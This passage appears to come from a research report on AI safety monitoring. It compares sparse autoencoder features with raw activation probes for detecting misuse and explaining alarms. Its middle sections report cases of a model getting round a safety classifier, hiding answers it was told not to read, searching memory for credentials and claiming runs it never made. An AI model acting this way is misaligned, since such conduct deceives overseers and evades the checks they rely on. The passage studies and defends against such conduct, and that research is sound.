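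Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic measured it in Mythos Preview with a probe and a model that describes activations in words, rather than with SAE features. In simulated audits, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. This suggests few false positives in ordinary work, although Anthropic cautions that they could be more common in high-stakes conversations. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

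All of this work used transcripts to investigate the model or improve its training, and Anthropic never used the feature values or probe scores directly as a training signal. By contrast, the probe of Cunningham and colleagues runs live.

### From an alarm to a decision

The same features can help explain a single alarm, even one raised by a probe on raw activations. The reviewer finds the token with the highest score, lists the features active there, and splits the score among them and the reconstruction error. Suppose a deception probe with no offset gives a score of 3.0 to one token of a coding agent's transcript.

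| Part of the activation | Value | Inner product with the probe | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for shell commands | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Feature for hiding activity | 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Feature for fictional villains | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Other features and the SAE's bias | | | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.5 |

The feature for shell commands has the highest value, but the one for hiding activity contributes four times as much to the alarm. The reviewer should look at passages that activate the second feature, including some that activate it about as strongly as the flagged text did. The feature's label usually comes from the passages that activate it most strongly, and weaker ones may have a different theme.

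The features indicate where to look and what might be wrong, but the decision depends on what happened there, so the reviewer next reads the transcript. If the user asked the agent to delete temporary files, the alarm is probably false. If the agent deleted the log of its own commands, the reviewer should escalate the case.

The timing of a feature's activity can also help. In one episode that Anthropic examined, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active during the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active later, when the model widened its stated margin of error to hide what it knew. The model's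 visible reasoning also revealed the cover-up, so a monitor that read only the text could have caught it. The features were more useful for judging whether the original search was deliberate.

### How far to trust a feature's label

A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature and still mislead a reviewer. Suppose a deception feature is active in 1,000 conversations, where 990 are about spies, scams or card games and 10 contain a lie by the model. The label "deception" fits all 1,000, but only 1% of the alarms concern the model's own behaviour. The refusal feature in Llama may be similar, responding to something related to refusal even when no refusal takes place.

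Features can also identify an action correctly without showing the intent behind it. When a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these, but written descriptions of the activations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

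A feature's effect on behaviour may not match its label. In another session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Anthropic reran the session while adding or subtracting the direction of a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, a moderate addition increased bad behaviour and a larger one led to refusals. A monitor that treats high activity in this feature as a warning could therefore raise an alarm before a refusal as well as before a dangerous action.

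### Finding shortcuts in a probe's training data

An SAE's labels don't need to be as reliable when it is used to inspect data, because people can check its suggestions against the texts. Peng and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues (2025), who used SAEs to find which qualities of a reply predict human preferences in data for training chatbots. Toxic replies were preferred unusually often and replies that emphasised environmental sustainability unusually rarely, and few developers would have thought to test for either pattern.

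The same method could find shortcuts in a monitor's training set. The builder would rank the features by how well each one separates harmful from harmless examples, read the descriptions of the top-ranked ones, and check whether each is related to harm. Smith and colleagues used a similar approach to notice the questions in their harmless prompts.

Suppose that 10 of 500 harmful prompts and 300 of 500 harmless ones contain a question. A rule that calls every prompt without a question harmful gets 490 + 300 = 790 of the 1,000 right, so it is 79% accurate even though it ignores whether the content is harmful. The probe's builder can count the questions directly, add examples until questions are equally common in both groups, and retrain the probe. If the new probe does better on prompts from other sources, the old one was probably relying on whether a prompt contained a question.

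This is a good use for an SAE even if the final monitor is a raw probe. The SAE needs to run only on the training examples, and if it misses a feature, the builder loses one clue rather than failing to detect an attack. A public SAE may be enough, in which case the builder doesn't need to train one.

### Neurons and written descriptions

Peng and colleagues prefer SAE features to neurons partly because descriptions of features are much more accurate. Newer results from Shone and Dunlap weaken this argument. Their neuron-based method also worked without labelled examples, so unexpected behaviour can be found without first training a dictionary. But neurons can give a reviewer more to read, because hundreds in each layer may matter at one token, compared with a few dozen active SAE features. A comparison on alarms would have to measure how quickly and accurately people reach a decision with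 each.

Instead of using lists, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested one on a model that tries to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. Its answers revealed both the game and the secret word. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, activation oracles were one of the two best tools that use activations, improving on chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

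Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a related tool that turns an activation into a short text. The paper's stated reason is that the outputs of SAEs and similar tools need interpretation. For Mythos 5, an agent used this tool to investigate transcripts that probes had flagged. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described a similar agent, which reviewed transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. Anthropic has thus moved towards explaining alarms with written descriptions, but it has not published a comparison showing that they lead to better decisions than SAE features.

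Written descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but readers are also more likely to believe them when they are wrong. Anthropic warns that its tool can hallucinate, and that a description shows an association in the activations rather than what the model is reasoning about. An SAE feature at least comes with a number and a set of passages that a reviewer can examine. Anthropic checked the descriptions of Mythos 5 by looking for recurring concepts and comparing some of the results with probes.

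*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies another problem. An oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Part of the standard training encourages this by having the oracle predict the tokens before and after the activations it receives. A builder can test for it by asking an ordinary language model the same questions about the transcript. If that model answers as well as the oracle, reading the activations added nothing.

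In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5.1 wrote that one version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. According to the description of its activations, it had never done those runs. The description was correct, but a careful reader of the transcript would have known this too, because the session had no tools for running code.

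## Choosing and combining bases for a deployment

Someone building a monitor has to decide whether to train a dictionary and where in the monitor to use it. In image processing, training a dictionary was worthwhile when the signals were of a narrow kind, the examples were representative, the training objective matched the task, the dictionary outperformed a well-tuned fixed basis, and the system had the resources to support it. Activations meet some of these conditions better than others.

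### The image record applied to activations

K-SVD gained most on narrow classes such as aligned passport photographs. A chatbot's traffic is about as varied as language, but an agent's tool calls or customer messages in Japanese are narrower, more like the passport photographs. A dictionary trained on a narrow class fails outside that class, which is why Horev, Bryt and Rubinstein object to specialised image dictionaries in *Adaptive Image Compression Using Sparse Dictionaries*. A specialised monitor would need a fallback, as the face compressor did.

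Representative examples are harder to get. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the average exchange has 1,000 tokens, a training sample of 8 billion tokens contains 8 million exchanges, of which about 800 are harmful. If those are spread evenly over 20 kinds of misuse, there are about 40 examples of each, too few to have much effect on an average squared error. The builder can add more harmful examples, but only of kinds somebody already knows about.

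The training objective of an SAE is its worst match for monitoring, because it rewards reconstructing activations rather than detection. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses public SAEs trained for general interpretability and leaves task-specific training to future work.

For a fair comparison with a learned basis, a fixed basis needs its own tuning, as the 128-parameter wavelet method did in MRI. Tillman and Mossing's best regularisation setting was 0.001 for probes on raw activations and 0.1 for probes on SAE features. Smaller values mean a stronger penalty, so reusing the SAE setting for the raw probe would have made the penalty 100 times too weak.

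Explanations from an SAE should also be compared with those from a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's, and found an SAE feature that did this with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored punctuation highest. Researchers can therefore find the shortcut a raw probe relies on without using an SAE, although the probe gives one mixed direction where an SAE can list several separate features.

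Keeping computation and relabelling low is the easiest condition to meet. In the earlier estimate, one encoder at one layer took about 2% of the model's computation. A builder can also avoid relabelling until the model changes by freezing the dictionary, as VVC's engineers did with their trained transforms.

### Where the comparison fails

Photographs have properties that mathematicians can describe. Neighbouring pixels are similar, which favours cosines, and objects have smooth outlines, which favour curvelets. Activations have no accepted model of this kind. Superposition is the nearest candidate, but it is disputed and does not predict which directions a model uses. Candès and Donoho proved that curvelets are close to the best possible choice for edges, but nobody can yet prove the same of a fixed basis for activations, so the builder has to test how well one works.

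"Fixed" also means something different for activations than for images. Pixels are raw measurements, so cosines and trained atoms both start from unprocessed data. Activations come from a network already trained on trillions of tokens, and a probe on them benefits from that training. A fixed basis may therefore be harder to outperform on activations than it was on images.

Detection differs from image restoration in two ways. A noisy photograph contains thousands of examples of the patches the program must clean, but a day's traffic does not come with labels for deception. A gain of 0.3 dB is also an average over a whole image, whereas a monitor's performance at a strict threshold depends on a few exchanges with unusually high scores.

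Finally, people who misuse a model may change their behaviour to avoid a monitor, a problem that does not arise in processing photographs. Kramár and colleagues warn that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### A fixed base with a small trained part

Image researchers also found a compromise between a formula and full training. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, noticed that the atoms K-SVD learns look regular, as if each were a simple combination of more basic patterns. They required the dictionary to have the form

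D = BA,

where B is a fixed analytic dictionary, such as cosines, and A is a trained matrix with at most p non-zero entries in each column. Every atom of D is then a weighted sum of at most p atoms of B.

Training alternates between coding the patches and updating the atoms, as in K-SVD, but the update is more restricted. The algorithm adds up the remainders of the patches that use an atom, weighting each by how strongly the patch uses it. A pursuit then looks for a combination of at most p base atoms close to that sum. In the earlier example, the remainders were (3, 4) and (6, 8). K-SVD moved the atom from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which cut the squared error from 80 to zero. If B contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1) and p is 1, the best allowed atom is (0, 1). The two patches use it with weights 4 and 8, and the squared error is 3² + 6² = 45. With p = 2, the atom can reach (0.6, 0.8).

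Each learned atom has to be restricted to a combination of a few base atoms during training. Rubinstein and colleagues found that training an unrestricted dictionary first and then approximating each atom this way worked poorly.

An experiment on three-dimensional medical scans used 1,000 atoms for blocks of 8×8×8 = 512 values, so K-SVD has to fit 512,000 numbers. With p = 16, the restricted version fits 16,000 numbers and their positions. Multiplying by D directly takes 512,000 multiplications. Multiplying by A takes 16,000, but the computer used in the experiment handled scattered entries about seven times less efficiently, so these count as 112,000. Applying the cosines along one dimension at a time adds about 20,000, for a total of about 132,000, or roughly a quarter of the multiplications needed to use D directly.

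The table shows their results for denoising a scan of a man's head. The times include training.

| Noise | Cosines (dB) | K-SVD (dB) | D = BA (dB) | Cosines (minutes) | K-SVD (minutes) | D = BA (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.46 | 41.56 | 41.57 | 14 | 719 | 34 |
| 20 | 37.77 | 38.02 | 38.10 | 6 | 294 | 14 |
| 50 | 32.79 | 33.08 | 33.56 | 2 | 100 | 6 |
| 100 | 29.60 | 29.47 | 29.72 | 1 | 47 | 4 |

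At low noise, neither K-SVD nor the restricted dictionary did much better than cosines. At a noise level of 50, the restricted dictionary had 16% less squared error than cosines and 10% less than K-SVD. At 100, K-SVD did worse than the cosines it had started from, because it had fitted some of the noise. The restricted dictionary overfitted less and still worked reasonably well when trained on 10,000 blocks instead of 80,000.

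The restriction can also lower quality. When Rubinstein and colleagues cleaned each slice of the head separately, with only 100 atoms of 64 pixels, K-SVD reached 40.13 dB at a noise level of 10, while the restricted dictionary reached 39.70 dB. Such a small dictionary has few numbers to fit, so it probably needed the restriction's protection less. Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad add in their survey that having fewer free numbers can reduce the local minima in which training gets stuck.

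A compact dictionary is also small enough to send with each compressed image. In the earlier example, a dictionary of 256 atoms with 64 pixels each took about 16 kilobytes. With only six entries per atom, and one byte for each entry's value and another for its position, it takes 3 kilobytes. Horev and colleagues built an image format that includes such a dictionary. It beat JPEG on all eight of their test images and came close to JPEG2000 on a few, but did not match JPEG2000 overall. In *Trainlets* (2016), Sulam, Ophir and colleagues later worked on extending dictionary training to larger image patches.

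An SAE could copy this structure directly, but B would need a substitute for cosines. One candidate is the set of vectors that a layer's neurons add to the residual stream, with each atom combining a few of them. For an SAE with 131,072 atoms of 4,608 numbers, allowing 16 neurons per atom would cut the trained numbers in the decoder from 604 million to 2.1 million. These vectors have no fast algorithm like the cosine transform's, so the design would reduce training data and storage more than computing time. It is speculative, but looser versions with a raw probe as the fixed core are closer to use.

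### Adding a dictionary to a probe

The simplest combination runs a raw probe on every token and uses the dictionary only when the probe raises an alarm. Published systems with this two-stage design use a language model as the second stage. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system passes exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of exchanges to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and one setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide.

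A second stage can help even if it is a weaker monitor than the first. McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with a small fine-tuned model, Gemma-3-1B, that performed worse than the probe. The combination outperformed both, which they take as a sign that the two use complementary information. An SAE may help less as a second stage because its features come from the same activations as the probe's score, while a language model takes the text as input.

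A dictionary that runs only on inputs the probe flags also cannot find an attack that the probe missed. It can only help rule out false alarms or explain true ones. To raise recall with this setup, the builder has to lower the probe's threshold and rely on the dictionary to filter out the extra false alarms.

Another option is to add a few SAE features to the probe's score:

s = w·x + b + Σ vᵢfᵢ(x).

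When a new kind of attack appears, the builder can freeze w, b and the SAE, and train only the 20 or so weights vᵢ. Suppose the old probe gives an attack a score of −0.5. A relevant feature with a value of 4 and a weight of 0.3 adds 1.2, which raises the score to 0.7 and triggers an alarm. If w can also change, the features can help only through their cut-offs.

Choosing features takes care when there are only a handful of labelled attacks, because a large search will find some groups of features that look good by luck. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes a search that extends each of the 50 best small groups with each of the 500 best single features, which gives up to 25,000 candidates for every group size.

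The available tests of this combination are indirect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds the value of the first principal component to 20 selected features, but that component is not trained to detect anything. Kantamneni and colleagues let a builder choose between raw and SAE probes, which did not help on average, but they did not combine the two. A feature that corrects a few of the raw probe's mistakes could improve a combined score even if it performs worse than the raw probe as a separate monitor.

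### Reconstruction error as a warning

A dictionary could also be used to detect inputs unlike anything the monitor was tested on. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the reasoning behind such methods. A few atoms should be enough to reconstruct a normal sample accurately, while an abnormal one should leave a larger error or need more atoms.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signs in one score,

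F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median squared error in training, zᵢ is the value of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on 1% of examples adds log 99 ≈ 4.6 for each unit of its value, and one active on half of them adds nothing. The SAE must be free to vary how many features it uses, so they avoid TopK.

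On a small version of GPT-2 trained on simple stories without typing errors, a score threshold three standard deviations above the normal mean caught 88.6% of texts with errors in 80% of their words and flagged 0.2% of clean texts. When only 20% of the words had errors, the scores overlapped much more with those of clean texts. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the score that used only the number of active features distinguished successful from unsuccessful hostile prompts with 68% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

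Unfamiliar text is often harmless. The average score was 528 for the stories, 569 when half the words had errors, and 600 for Shakespeare. A high score is therefore a reason to distrust the monitor's verdict, and perhaps to send the exchange to another reviewer, but not evidence of misuse. The score does not depend on any single feature, and Suresh and colleagues report that it stayed stable when they retrained the SAE from a different random start, so retraining would not require redoing any labels.

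A threshold set on one kind of harmless input may not transfer to another. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.999 when using an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect attacks on models that read images and text. But the errors were consistently smaller on the harmless collection used to set the threshold than on another harmless collection, so a threshold just above the first collection's errors would flag much of the second.

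An SAE's features may be a better warning of unfamiliar inputs than its reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and compare each image's features with the average for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, with 5% false alarms, this method detected 74% of images from unfamiliar sources, compared with 66% for the best of seven rival methods. On ResNet-50, an older network, it detected 69.5%, compared with 70.7% for the best rival. Part of the gain on the transformer came from reading several layers. Adding intermediate layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector even more, so a fair comparison should give rival methods those layers too.

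| Design | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary consulted after a probe's alarm | With a language model as the second stage, where it worked well |
| A few frozen SAE features added to a raw probe | Only indirectly |
| Reconstruction error or unusual features as a warning | Directly, with strong results on a toy model and on images, and a weak result on Llama |

### A worked decision

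Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A raw probe catches 90% of the harmful exchanges at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and adding a dictionary would raise the share caught to 92%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| | Raw probe | With the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 900 | 920 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
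| Precision | 8.3% | 8.4% |

The dictionary catches 20 more harmful exchanges a day, but reviewers would hardly notice, since 11 of every 12 alarms are still false.

Running the full encoder on all traffic takes 2.2% of the model's computation, as much as the model needs for 220,000 exchanges. Each extra harmful exchange caught therefore takes as much computation as 11,000 exchanges. For the same computation, a language model as large as the monitored one could read the 220,000 exchanges with the highest probe scores. If harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, these would include about 99% of the harmful exchanges. To match the dictionary, the language model would have to recognise 93% of the harmful exchanges it reads and flag fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. That is demanding, because Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks in Kramár and colleagues' tests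 and flagged 14% of harmless security questions. The builder should still try the language model first, because it needs no dictionary.

If 20 features are enough, the running cost is close to zero and people's time becomes the main expense. If each feature has a 30% chance of surviving a retraining, about 14 would need replacing. Selecting, testing and labelling the replacements at three hours each would take 42 hours per retraining, in return for 20 extra catches a day. For serious misuse, that would be worthwhile if the two-point gain were real, but most comparisons of SAE and raw probes give little reason to expect one.

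Now suppose the dictionary catches nothing extra but halves the time needed to review an alarm, from six minutes to three. Reviewing the 10,900 daily alarms would then take 545 hours instead of 1,090, so one day's saving would offset 500 hours of relabelling. The encoder has to run only on exchanges that raised an alarm. Even if the system must rerun the model on those exchanges to recover the activations, doing so takes about as much computation as a single extra catch did before.

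The company could also use the time saved by faster review to check more alarms. With the same bell curves, reviewing twice as many would raise the probe's recall to about 93.4% and catch 34 more harmful exchanges a day, which is more than the dictionary's direct gain of 20.

This case depends on a benefit that nobody has demonstrated. Misleading feature labels could also make reviewers dismiss correct alarms. If they dismissed 3% of the 900 correct alarms, they would miss 27 a day. And if a language model first removed 90% of the false alarms, people would have about 1,900 alarms left to review, so halving the review time would save only 95 hours.

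### Tests to run before training a dictionary

The builder can start with the tests that need the fewest resources. If the dictionary fails test 3 or 4, it can't be used as a detector, but it could still help reviewers, so test 5 is worth running either way.

1. Improve the raw monitor. Try several layers, pooling rules and penalties, add harmless examples that resemble attacks, and put a language model behind the probe. A dictionary is worth considering only if recall or review time still falls short of the target.
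2. Train a fresh raw probe on half of the attacks that the monitor misses and test it on the other half. If it catches them, more labels are the cheaper remedy. The case for a dictionary is stronger if the fresh probe fails because there are too few labels.
3. Add about 20 features from a public SAE to the raw probe, or from a small pilot SAE if the model has no public one. Compare the two monitors at a 0.1% false-positive rate on at least 600 independent attacks of kinds absent from training. If the combined monitor catches 24 that the raw probe misses and loses 12 that it caught, the net gain of 12 is twice the typical chance difference of √36 = 6. A gain at least this large relative to chance justifies continuing.
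4. Repeat test 3 with random directions that have the same kind of cut-off, and with an SAE whose encoder stayed random. The result supports training if the trained features catch more attacks than both controls by the same standard.
5. Give reviewers alarms with known answers, including extra harmful cases, and assign each alarm at random to a list of features, a language model's summary, or the transcript alone. A dictionary is justified if the list saves clearly more time than the summary and reviewers dismiss no more harmful cases. This result is enough even if the dictionary failed as a detector.
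6. Fine-tune the borrowed SAE on a sample of the monitored traffic and repeat whichever of the earlier tests it passed. Training a full-sized dictionary is justified if the specialised version does better than the borrowed one.
7. Train at least three copies from different random starts, and try one on the next version of the model. The builder should deploy the dictionary if the gain appears every time and is worth more than the relabelling it requires.
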